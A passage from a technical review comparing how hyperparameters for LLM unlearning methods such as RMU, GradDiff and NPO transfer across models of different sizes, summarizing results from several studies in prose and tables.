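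Adaptive RMU's advantage over RMU was larger in the later layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, its accuracy was 15.6% lower than RMU's on biology and 9.6% lower on cybersecurity. Over layers 3 to 10, the differences were 13.1% and 3.6%.

Dang and colleagues then ran Adaptive RMU at every layer from 3 to 31 on three more models. For some of these layers, the table lists WMDP biology accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy, both in per cent.

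| Unlearn layer (relative depth) | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 5 (0.16) | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 (0.22) | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 (0.25) | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 10 (0.31) | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 13 (0.41) | 26.0 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 |
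| 17 (0.53) | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 21 (0.66) | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 25 (0.78) | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |

The layers where unlearning works differ even between models of almost the same size. At layer 10, Adaptive RMU worked well on biology in Yi-6B and Mistral-7B but had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B. At layer 8 it failed on Yi-6B, even though it brought biology accuracy down to 26% at both layers 7 and 9. Activation norms probably don't explain the failure at layer 8, because they are unlikely to jump at one layer and return at the next, and the method adjusts for them anyway. Each result apparently comes from a single run, so another seed might have worked.

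In each model, there were five layers at which Adaptive RMU reduced accuracy on both WMDP subjects to 35% or below and lowered MMLU by at most four points. These were layers 7, 9, 13, 19 and 20 in Yi-6B, layers 5 to 8 and 21 in Llama-3-8B, and layers 5, 6, 7, 16 and 17 in Mistral-7B. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but only layer 7 meets them in all three models. Li and colleagues also chose layer 7 for Zephyr.

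Dang and colleagues say the method reduces tuning because the user no longer searches over the coefficient and the layer together, but they concede that the multiple still needs a grid search. The size of the reduction depends on whether one multiple suits every layer, and in Llama-3-8B a multiple of 5 failed at every layer from 10 to 13. If the user had to try all four multiples at each layer of an 80-layer model, the search would take 320 runs, which would not reduce tuning much at 70B.

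The experiments also don't show how the method behaves as models grow. All four models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral. Dang and colleagues list the restriction to models of about 7B as a limitation and attribute it to a lack of compute. The norm-based target should adjust automatically to a wider or deeper model, but they did not test it on one.

### The same settings on different data

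Settings copied from one unlearning task can fail on another, even with the same model. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the economics, law and physics subjects in MMLU, keeping the settings from the WMDP runs. At layer 7, accuracy on all three subjects fell to between 24% and 27%. Accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell more than 19 points, from 58.9% to 39.4%, whereas the WMDP run at the same layer had lowered MMLU accuracy by three points. No other layer brought all three subjects near chance while preserving accuracy on the rest.

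The retain text mattered too, as it had for Li and colleagues. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with the biology and cybersecurity retain sets, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers. At layers 6 and 10 it removed the WMDP knowledge, but MMLU fell to about 30%. On average, 20.8% of the words in the biology retain set also appeared in the forget set, as did 27.5% of those in the cybersecurity retain set. RMU has to lengthen activations on the forget text and leave them unchanged on the retain text, which gets harder the more the two have in common.

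### RMU on two much smaller models

The norm argument should apply to small models as well as large ones. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) ran RMU on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million parameters, 28 layers). Kaleem taught each model the birth cities of invented people, then tried to remove the cities of 48 of them. A run passed if accuracy on those 48 fell to 15% or below, accuracy on the people whose cities were to be kept stayed at 80% or more of its starting value, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by no more than 20%.

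RMU never passed on GPT-2. The first attempt steered every token at layer 6, and accuracy on the forget set stayed at 100% while perplexity rose. This happened because the first token of each prompt has an activation norm of about 3,000 in GPT-2, compared with about 87 for the other tokens. The first token therefore dominated the squared loss, and nearly all of the update went into changing that token's activation.

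Leaving out the first token solved that problem but exposed another. Prompts about the people to forget and the people to keep share templates, such as "was born in the city of", so the forget and retain losses conflicted on identical words. Forget accuracy fell no lower than 99%. Kaleem then steered only the last token of the prompt and the answer, and moved the unlearn layer to 9 of 12, the first layer where a linear probe could read the city, but these changes still weren't enough.

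The same configuration did pass on Qwen3, at layer 21 of 28, the same relative depth of 0.75. An earlier run of 600 steps missed the target, and a longer run reached it after 1,000 steps, with forget accuracy at 14.9% and perplexity 19.5% higher, both just inside the limits. Kaleem reports one seed. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on half of the forgotten people then raised its accuracy on the other half far more than the same treatment did for people it had never been taught about, so unlearning had not erased the facts.

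GPT-2's activation norm of 87 is at least 13 times the norm in Zephyr's early layers, which Dang and colleagues found to be below 6.5. The square-root rule predicts that GPT-2's norms would be less than half the size of Zephyr's, because its width is only 768. A typical activation entry is about 3 in GPT-2 and at most 0.1 in Zephyr's early layers. The two measurements come from different relative depths, but depth would have to account for a 30-fold difference in entry size. Activation norms evidently depend more on how developers built and trained a model than on how many parameters it has.

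Kaleem set the target at 3.5 times the average token norm. For one of the smallest models in use, which has a norm of 87, this rule would give a coefficient of about 305, close to the 300 that Li and colleagues used for Yi-34B. A coefficient near 300 therefore doesn't imply that a model is large.

### Searches that found no good setting

Two further studies tuned RMU as a baseline for their own methods, and it performed badly in both. Researchers have less reason to tune a competing method well, but the failures are still some evidence of how RMU's settings behave.

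In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tried to remove specific strings from two models. Some were email and web addresses that the models had memorised in training, and others were invented social security numbers that the researchers had taught them. They tuned each method on the email and social security tasks and reused the email settings for web addresses. The table gives RMU's scores, averaged over six random splits. An efficacy of 100 means that, for every target string, at least one key token is no longer among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. Specificity is the percentage of the other memorised strings that the model still completes.

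| Strings to remove | Llama-3-8B: efficacy / specificity | GPT-J-6B: efficacy / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 13 / 39 | 20 / 22 |
| Email addresses | 15 / 33 | 16 / 45 |
| Web addresses | 12 / 42 | not tested |

RMU suppressed few of the target strings and destroyed more than half of those it should have kept. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score changed by less than half a point, so a test of general ability would have missed the damage. Specificity also varied across the six splits, with standard deviations of 15 to 24 points for the same model, method and settings.

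The search explains only part of this. RMU scrambles the model's representations of a kind of text, and email addresses look alike, so it is hard to scramble some addresses and spare others. Kaleem's shared templates and Dang and colleagues' overlapping retain sets caused the same difficulty, and changing the steering coefficient won't fix it.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) chose settings with Optuna, which picks each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. They ran searches of 30 trials each on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7B total parameters and 2.4B active. Each trial unlearned the model, stopping before its predictions on Wikipedia text changed by more than a fixed limit, and then fine-tuned it on related hazardous text. The goal was to find the settings that made the answer least likely after this fine-tuning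 attack.

For some models, which the paper doesn't name, the search chose a learning rate so small that RMU never reached the drift limit. Sondej and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU is inadequate for those models. Their WMDP biology results suggest that RMU had almost no effect on two models. Before any attack, the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.159 with RMU and 0.160 without unlearning, and on Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.067 in both cases.

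The search space is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Its learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, while Dang and colleagues' successful runs used 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its coefficients ranged from 0.001 to 100, which excluded 300, and the scale was logarithmic, so 60% of the range lies below 1 and about three quarters lies below 6.5. If the norms in Llama-3.1-8B resemble Zephyr's, much of that range is too small to steer anything at layers 11 and 16, two of the three layers searched. Thirty trials over the learning rate, coefficient and layer may have missed a working combination.

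RMU did better in the same study when Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Qwen3.5-9B's tendency to give cruel answers about animals. Before any attack, RMU cut the probability of the harmful answers from 0.128 to 0.034, lower than any other method, including their own, which reached 0.090. RMU had no effect on biology with the same model and search space.

### Relative depth or activation norm

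| Model | Layers | Unlearn layer (relative depth) | Steering coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 32 | 7 (0.22) | 5 × activation norm | Near chance on WMDP, MMLU down 2 to 3.5 points |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9 (0.75) | 3.5 × activation norm | Failed |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 21 (0.75) | 3.5 × activation norm | Passed narrowly, one seed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6, 11 or 16 (0.19, 0.34 or 0.50) | 0.001 to 100, searched | No effect on WMDP biology |

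Activation norm is the better guide to the steering coefficient. It explains why 6.5 stops working at layer 11 of Zephyr, and it shows that using 6.5 on GPT-2 sets a target less than a tenth as long as a typical activation. Measuring the norm takes one pass over some forget text, excluding the first token. The norm gives a range for the coefficient, from somewhat above the norm to the point where the model's general ability starts to fall. In these studies, coefficients of 3.5 and 5 times the norm worked.

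Relative depth is useful for deciding where to start looking for the unlearn layer. A depth of about 0.2 worked on every model of 6 to 8 billion parameters that Dang and colleagues tried, but those models all have 32 layers, so Yi-34B is the only deeper model that supports the rule. Kaleem's layer, at a depth of 0.75, doesn't fit it. Fine-tuning had just added the facts in that study, and the model may have stored them in different layers from the knowledge it gained in pre-training. A user moving to an 80-layer model could reasonably try a few layers between 13 and 18, and should also test neighbouring layers, given what happened at layer 8 of Yi-6B.

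Both guides still require tuning, because models of similar size differ so much. With the same multiple at the same layer, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all its biology knowledge, while Mistral-7B lost nearly all of it. That gap is as large as any between Li and colleagues' 7B and 34B models. Comparing models of different sizes that share a design and training recipe would show the effect of size more clearly.

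The norm rule does not explain the coefficients of 300. Dang and colleagues found that a coefficient has to exceed the activation norm, but 300 may exceed it slightly or by a factor of a hundred. Measuring Yi-34B's activation norm at layer 15 would show by how much.

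## Learning rates and loss weights for gradient ascent and NPO

The main settings to transfer for gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO are the learning rate and the retain weight, since these methods have no unlearn layer or steering coefficient. Three studies chose these settings for models of more than one size, and in all three the learning rate differed between models. Wang and colleagues used Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used models with 2.7, 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) used models with 20 to 210 million parameters, trained for the study.

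### One retain weight for two models

Wang and colleagues ran GradDiff, NPO and several other methods on the TOFU tasks, using Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. One of the other methods, which they call KL, combines gradient ascent with a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions on retain text close to the original model's.

It is hard to compare settings when one run forgets more and another keeps more. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models after each run:

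$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

They looked for the largest α that kept extraction strength on the retain data at 95% of its original value for Phi-1.5, or 90% for Llama-2-7B. They then compared the mixed models by extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

They tried eight retain weights between 1 and 100 and recommended one value per method for both models. The table instead lists the weight that produced the lowest extraction strength on the forget set.

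| Method (recommended weight) | Phi-1.5: Forget01 / 05 / 10 | Llama-2-7B: Forget01 / 05 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff (2) | 1 and 2 tied / 10 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 2 |
| KL (10) | 20 / 20 / 4 | 20 / 10 / 10 |
| NPO (20) | 1 / 100 / 20 | 50 / 50 / 10 |

The recommended weight was best or tied for best in five of the 18 cases, two on Phi-1.5 and three on Llama-2-7B. It sometimes did much worse than the best weight. On Forget05 with Llama-2-7B, GradDiff left an extraction strength of 0.34 at the recommended weight and 0.09 at a weight of 4. On the same task with Phi-1.5, KL left 0.38 at the recommended weight and 0.17 at 20.

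These gaps don't prove that each model needs its own weight, because the scores vary erratically between neighbouring weights. On Forget10 with Llama-2-7B, GradDiff's score rose from 0.10 at a weight of 2 to 0.32 at 4, then fell from 0.39 at 7 to 0.28 at 10. The mixing step adds more noise. On Forget05 with Phi-1.5, KL at the recommended weight kept an extraction strength of 0.382 on the retain data, below the target of 0.421 (95% of the original). Missing the retention target can make a run look better at forgetting than it is.

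The sweep does rule out some values for Llama-2-7B. GradDiff removed almost nothing from Forget05 at a weight of 100. NPO left a score of 0.61 on that task at a weight of 1, which Zhang and colleagues had suggested, and 0.11 at a weight of 20. On Phi-1.5 the weight often made little difference. GradDiff's score on Forget10 was 0.53 before unlearning and stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 across the whole range. No weight worked in this case, so a weight taken from Llama-2-7B would do about as well as any other, but that would not show that good weights transfer.

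The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Phi-1.5 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues also varied the rate for KL by factors of ten. On Llama-2-7B, 10⁻⁵ was best for all three tasks. On Phi-1.5, 10⁻⁵ was best only for Forget01, and 10⁻⁶ was best for the other two, so these results do not consistently support using a higher rate for the smaller model. The choice of rate mattered on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B, where KL left 0.10 at the best rate, 0.54 at a rate ten times higher and 0.41 at a rate ten times lower.

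The methods' ranking did not carry over from Llama-2-7B to Phi-1.5 either. At the recommended weights, GradDiff did best on Llama-2-7B for Forget01 and Forget10, and KL did best for Forget05. On Phi-1.5, NPO did best for Forget01, and plain gradient ascent did best for Forget05 and Forget10. Gradient ascent's lead on Forget05 is doubtful, because extraction strength on reworded versions of the questions barely changed (0.237 before and 0.235 after).

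Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models are harder to unlearn, and most of their scores support this. On Forget10, GradDiff removed 88% of Llama-2-7B's extraction strength but 7% of Phi-1.5's. However, the two models come from different developers, and Llama-2-7B was allowed to lose 10% of its retention while Phi-1.5 could lose only 5%. On Forget01, NPO removed more from the smaller model, with 79% removed from Phi-1.5 and 68% from Llama-2-7B.

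### Why RMU could work at layer 21

For RMU, Wang and colleagues recommend layer 9 with a steering coefficient of 4 on Phi-1.5, and layer 21 with a coefficient of 2 on Llama-2-7B. Dang and colleagues found that a coefficient of 6.5 was too small from layer 11 onwards on Zephyr-7B, which has the same depth and width as Llama-2-7B, so a coefficient of 2 at layer 21 ought to fail too.

The two studies used different tests of success. Without mixing, RMU severely damaged both models on all three tasks, reducing extraction strength to zero on the retain data as well as the forget set. Dang and colleagues would have seen such damage in the MMLU score. Wang and colleagues mixed the damaged model with the original until retention recovered, then measured the remaining forgetting. After mixing, RMU had lowered Llama-2-7B's extraction strength from 0.80 to 0.51 on Forget01, from 0.77 to 0.40 on Forget05,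 and only from 0.83 to 0.75 on Forget10.

The collapse probably came from the low weight on the retain loss. Wang and colleagues' formula for RMU gives this loss a weight of 1, whereas Dang and colleagues used 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. A weight of 1 barely constrains the retain activations, so training can damage the model at almost any layer.

The steering coefficient seems to have mattered little. At the middle layer of Llama-2-7B on Forget01, Wang and colleagues got an extraction strength of 0.513 with a coefficient of zero, which removes the random direction and just pulls activations towards zero, and 0.509 with a coefficient of 4. The best layer was the deepest on Forget01, the middle one on Forget05 and the shallowest on Forget10. The recommended coefficient of 2 is also uncertain, because the Llama-2-7B scores in their main comparison match the sweep's results for 4.

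The target may also have been longer than the coefficient suggests. Wang and colleagues draw each entry of the random vector between 0 and 1 and do not mention scaling the vector to unit length. Without scaling, a vector with 4,096 such entries has a length of about 37, so a coefficient of 2 would give a target with a length of about 74, which could exceed the activation norm even in late layers. Either way, layer 21 on Llama-2-7B is poor evidence against the activation-norm argument.

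### Learning rates that don't follow size

Liu and colleagues tested SKU, a method for stopping models from giving harmful answers, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model. SKU trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers, including ones that don't match the question, and to respond differently from the original on normal prompts. It then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. They compared SKU with gradient ascent, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers, and the "task vector" method, which trains a copy on the harmful answers alone before the same subtraction.

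| | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights of SKU's three losses | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 2.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, original model | 54% | 57% | 55.5% |
| Harmful answers, gradient ascent | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, harmless fine-tuning | 18.5% | 52% | 53% |
| Harmful answers, task vector | 29.5% | 35% | 37% |
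| Harmful answers, SKU | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Perplexity on normal prompts, original model | 31.5 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Perplexity on normal prompts, gradient ascent | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Perplexity on normal prompts, SKU | 25.5 | 24.9 | 24.3 |

The learning rate drops tenfold from OPT-2.7B to Llama-2-7B and returns to its original value at 13B. Liu and colleagues don't explain this or list other rates that they tried. They trained the two Llama models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, but they don't mention LoRA for OPT-2.7B. LoRA often takes a higher learning rate than full training, so the rates for OPT-2.7B and Llama-2-7B may not be comparable. The difference between the Llama models is harder to explain, because both use LoRA and the same loss weights. The 13B run also used half the batch size, which would usually call for a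 lower rate.

Gradient ascent ruined all three models, as their perplexity shows. Their low rate of harmful answers means little, because the GPT-4 judge counted blank or random replies as harmless. Liu and colleagues listed one learning rate per model for all the methods, with up to 1,000 steps. On Llama-2-7B, harmful answers had already fallen to 5% after 200 steps, but perplexity kept climbing. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model, so the collapse at 13B may be due as much to the settings as to the model's size.

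After SKU, 3% of answers were harmful at every model size, but simpler methods left more harmful answers in the larger models. The task vector's rate rose from 29.5% to 37%. SKU without the wrong-question answers went from 25.5% to 28.5% and 34.5%, and SKU without the drift on normal prompts went from 3% to 5.5% and 8.5%. With 100 test prompts per set, any single increase could be due to chance, although the rate rose with model size for all three methods. A simpler method that looks adequate on a small model may therefore leave more harmful answers in a larger one.

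### Models from 20 to 210 million parameters

Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models from scratch on the same 10,000 invented biographies. This avoided the differences in training data that studies of released models have to accept. Each biography gave a person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people. The models learned to answer questions about the other half from their biographies alone, with about 80% accuracy.

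Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute, such as the employer, for people whose questions the models had never seen in training. They used only the question form of each fact, not the biographies. The methods were GradDiff, SimNPO, and training the model to reply "I don't know". Runs lasted 20 epochs, with three random seeds each.

They searched four learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and six retain weights from 1 to 25.

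| Model size | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Retain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 8 | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| 50M | 8 | 512 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| 124M | 12 | 768 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 |
| 210M | 12 | 1,024 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 |

The larger models needed a lower learning rate and a slightly higher retain weight. Both values were at the edge of the search range, so the best settings could lie outside it. The best settings found stayed the same from 20M to 50M and from 124M to 210M, where only the width and the number of attention heads changed. They changed between 50M and 124M, where the models also became deeper.

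After unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues tested each fact by asking about it directly and by giving the model the start of a biography and letting it fill in the attribute. On the 20M model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20%, but the model could still complete many of the biographies, especially for people who had appeared more often in training. Larger models suppressed the answers to the questions more fully but could still complete more of the same facts in biographies. SimNPO gave the same pattern. Training the models to say "I don't know" hardly affected the biographies, which the 20M model still completed with over 98% accuracy.

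When a large model is tuned on question-and-answer scores alone, the settings that lower those scores fastest may just train the model to avoid one kind of prompt.

Size may be only part of the cause, though. The two larger models also had a learning rate 2.5 times lower and a higher retain weight, and this gentler training might have preserved more biographies. Comparing 20M with 50M, or 124M with 210M, would remove this problem because each pair shared its settings.

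Krishnan and colleagues then used GradDiff and SimNPO to remove real facts, such as capital cities and book authors, from OLMo-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data. The learning rates that worked were between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 16 to 40 times lower than for the 210M model. The retain weight also fell, from 25 to 5 or 10. During the search, the model collapsed more often than it forgot properly. MMLU scores stayed level while the model's free-form answers got worse, so Krishnan and colleagues used open-ended questions to choose their settings instead.

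### What pretraining theory offers

Developers face a similar problem when they pretrain large models, because searching for a learning rate at full size takes too much compute. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang and colleagues, proposes a solution called μTransfer. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by about the same amount whatever the width, but each output of a wider layer sums over more weights, so doubling the width roughly doubles the change in the output at the same learning rate. μTransfer therefore scales the learning rate of the inner layers in proportion to one over the width, and also rescales the starting weights and the final layer. With these changes, the best learning rate for a narrow model should also be the best for a wide one. Yang and colleagues tested the method by tuning a 40-million-parameter model and using its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter one.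 The tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run.

None of the three unlearning studies cites this work, but their learning rates can be compared with the rule's predictions. The last column gives those predictions, calculated by taking the learning rate of the smallest model in each study and lowering it in proportion to the increase in width.

| Study | Model | Width | Rate used | Rate predicted by width |
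|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | (starting point) |
| | 50M | 512 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | 124M | 768 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | 210M | 1,024 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | OLMo-7B | 4,096 | 2 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | (starting point) |
| | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Liu and colleagues | OPT-2.7B | 2,560 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | (starting point) |
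| | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The rule predicts the right direction for the models that Krishnan and colleagues trained and comes within a factor of two. It matches Wang and colleagues' rates exactly, but that is a single pair, and lower rates did better in their own sweep on Phi-1.5. OLMo-7B needed a rate 2.5 to 6 times lower than predicted, which suggests that something besides width matters, perhaps depth or how the model learned the facts. The Liu figures don't fit the rule at all, though it doesn't apply directly to LoRA's extra matrices.

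μTransfer probably won't solve the problem for unlearning. The theory describes training from random starting weights, whereas unlearning starts from a trained model, and most developers do not say whether their released models use the parameterization μTransfer requires. The theory also concerns the size of each update, while unlearning also requires the user to decide when to stop and how to balance two competing losses. A well-scaled learning rate would make gradient ascent behave similarly at two widths, but the model would still collapse if gradient ascent ran for too long.

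### Whether repeated tuning is necessary

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *UnlearningSoup* that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. In their example, a user needs up to seven training runs to find good settings, then six more after changing the model or dataset. They ask whether the user could skip most of those runs.

They first examined why tuning is so slow, using TOFU's Forget10 task and Llama-3.2-1B. They scored each model by its distance from perfect forgetting and perfect retention:

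$$\text{deviation} = 100\sqrt{(\text{forget score})^2 + (1-\text{retain score})^2}$$

A model with an extraction strength of 0.1 on the forget set and 0.7 on the retain set would have a deviation score of about 32, where lower is better. As training went on, the loss kept improving but the deviation score fell and then rose again, so the loss can't be used to decide when to stop training. Models from different runs were close enough together that averaging their weights often gave a better model than any of them.

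Their main method, EfficientSoup, needs only two unlearning runs. In their main experiments, these runs used the default settings from each method's original paper and differed only in random seed. A search first mixes the better run with the original model in different proportions, much as Wang and colleagues did, then mixes the best result with the other run. Each trial requires only a test of extraction strength, which took about three seconds on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with about 20 minutes for an NPO run. A companion method, PerformanceSoup, averages the models left over from a normal search and gives better ones more weight.

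Yang and colleagues compared EfficientSoup with the best of seven tuned runs on six models. One score measures forgetting and retention together, and the other, from an AI judge, measures the quality of answers to the forgotten questions. Higher is better for both. These are the NPO results on Forget10, with the tuned model before the arrow and EfficientSoup after it.

| Model | Forgetting and retention | Answer quality | GPU-hours |
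|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.72 → 7.08 | 4.45 → 5.27 | 2.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.19 → 7.29 | 4.37 → 5.35 | 3.7 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.62 → 6.82 | 1.01 → 1.63 | 8.4 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.46 → 6.58 | 5.09 → 5.81 | 3.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.77 → 6.73 | 4.48 → 4.97 | 4.5 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.83 → 7.05 | 2.17 → 3.20 | 9.3 → 2.8 |

The saving of about 70% comes mostly from doing two runs instead of seven, so it depends on how long the user would otherwise have searched. Two runs at default settings, mixed with the original model, also gave better results than the best of seven tuned runs at every size. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the search picks mixtures by extraction strength, which also counts towards the forgetting and retention score.

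Mixing also made the settings matter less. On Llama-3.2-3B with GradDiff, Yang and colleagues tried pairs of runs that differed in random seed, learning rate (10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) or retain weight (1 and 0.5). The final scores were 7.78, 7.69 and 7.78. Rerunning this search at each model size takes little compute and is a kind of rule transfer. However, the test varied the learning rate and retain weight only by a factor of two, and Wang and colleagues saw much larger losses at a factor of ten.

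After tuning with NPO, the 1B to 3B models scored between 4.4 and 5.1 for answer quality, while the 7B and 8B models scored 2.2 and 1.0, even though the larger models had higher combined scores for forgetting and retention. A user who selected settings by the combined score would have picked a larger model that answers badly. Mixing improved the answers but left the 8B model at 1.63, well below the original model's 6.14. GradDiff's answers were poor at every size, with tuned scores under 0.4.

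For WMDP and MUSE, Yang and colleagues started from the best TOFU settings and tuned for five more runs. They report that this usually found good values faster than starting from scratch. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, EfficientSoup with NPO reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 27.4%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 51.2%, a much larger loss of general ability than RMU caused on the same model.

Mixing in the original model could also bring back some of what unlearning removed. On Llama-3.2-3B, Yang and colleagues found that the mixed models resisted jailbreaks and questions in other languages about as well as tuned ones, while under relearning some did better and some worse. They did not test a model larger than 8B, and they note that a mixture can only be as good as the runs that go into it. At 70B, two runs would still take far less compute than seven, but NPO's poor answers at 7B and 8B are a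 reason to check the text a mixture generates before trusting it.

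## One unlearning recipe on Llama 3 at 1B, 3B and 8B

Most of the models compared so far came from different developers or used different settings, so size was rarely the only difference. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) ran GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they report a single set of training settings.

### The benchmark and the recipe

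Their benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 short questions with one correct answer each, such as "What is the capital of France?". The facts come from Wikidata, the structured database that Wikipedia draws on. Borisiuk and colleagues ranked them by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, then built one forget set from the least-viewed (rare) facts and another from the most-viewed (popular) ones, each covering 5%, 10% or 15% of the benchmark. The retain set is everything in neither forget set.

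They first fine-tuned each model on all the questions for five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so that it would know the facts before unlearning. They then ran unlearning for two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Both stages used LoRA.

These values came from a grid search over the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the LoRA matrices. Borisiuk and colleagues list no separate values for the 1B and 3B models, and they don't say which size they searched on. They also don't report RMU's unlearn layer or steering coefficient. The 1B model has 16 layers and the 8B model has 32, so layer 7 would be at a relative depth of 0.44 in the 1B model and 0.22 in the 8B model.

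### Scores at each size

For the 10% forget sets, the table gives recall on the forget set before the slash and on the retain set after it. Recall here is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's reply.

| Facts removed | Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | 16 / 13 | 21 / 34 | 97 / 99 |
| | GA | 2 / 6 | 5 / 13 | 63 / 87 |
| | GradDiff | 13 / 13 | 5 / 32 | 85 / 98 |
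| | NPO | 7 / 9 | 5 / 23 | 76 / 94 |
| | RMU | 13 / 9 | 19 / 24 | 73 / 62 |
| Popular | None | 46 / 13 | 82 / 34 | 100 / 99 |
| | GA | 10 / 8 | 9 / 9 | 19 / 41 |
| | GradDiff | 33 / 12 | 53 / 32 | 100 / 99 |
| | NPO | 13 / 9 | 54 / 13 | 41 / 83 |
| | RMU | 35 / 10 | 53 / 25 | 88 / 60 |

The recipe failed to transfer before unlearning began. Fine-tuning taught the 8B model nearly every fact, but the 3B model recalled only 34% of the retain facts and the 1B model 13%. The smaller models probably didn't lack capacity, because Krishnan and colleagues' 210M model learned six facts about each of 10,000 invented people. They probably needed more epochs or different fine-tuning settings.

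A model can't unlearn facts it never learned, so the low forget scores at 1B and 3B are weak evidence of unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues concede this and call 8B the smallest size worth using for their question. The small models did know some popular facts, partly from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the 1B, 3B and 8B models recalled 10%, 38% and 54% of the most popular 15% of facts, and each recalled 5% or less of the rarest 15%.

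The cleanest result in the table was GradDiff at 3B, which cut recall of rare facts from 21% to 5% and recall on the retain set only from 34% to 32%. With the same settings, GradDiff removed less than a fifth of rare-fact recall at 1B and 8B. RMU did badly throughout. In four of its six runs, recall fell proportionally more on the retain set than on the forget set.

The loss of general ability varied more regularly with model size. With GA, GradDiff and NPO, MMLU accuracy fell most on the 1B model and least on the 8B. After GA on popular facts, for example, it fell by 4.9 points at 1B, 2.2 at 3B and 1.1 at 8B. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by three to five points at every size, with no such trend. The MMLU figures need some caution, because the 8B model scored about 55% after unlearning 5% of the facts and about 66% after unlearning 10%, although unlearning fewer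 facts should have done less harm.

### The gap between rare and popular facts

On the 8B model, GA left 87% retain recall after removing rare facts and 41% after removing popular ones. When asked for the capital of France, the unlearned 8B model once answered "LaBaguette". The next table shows this gap across sizes.

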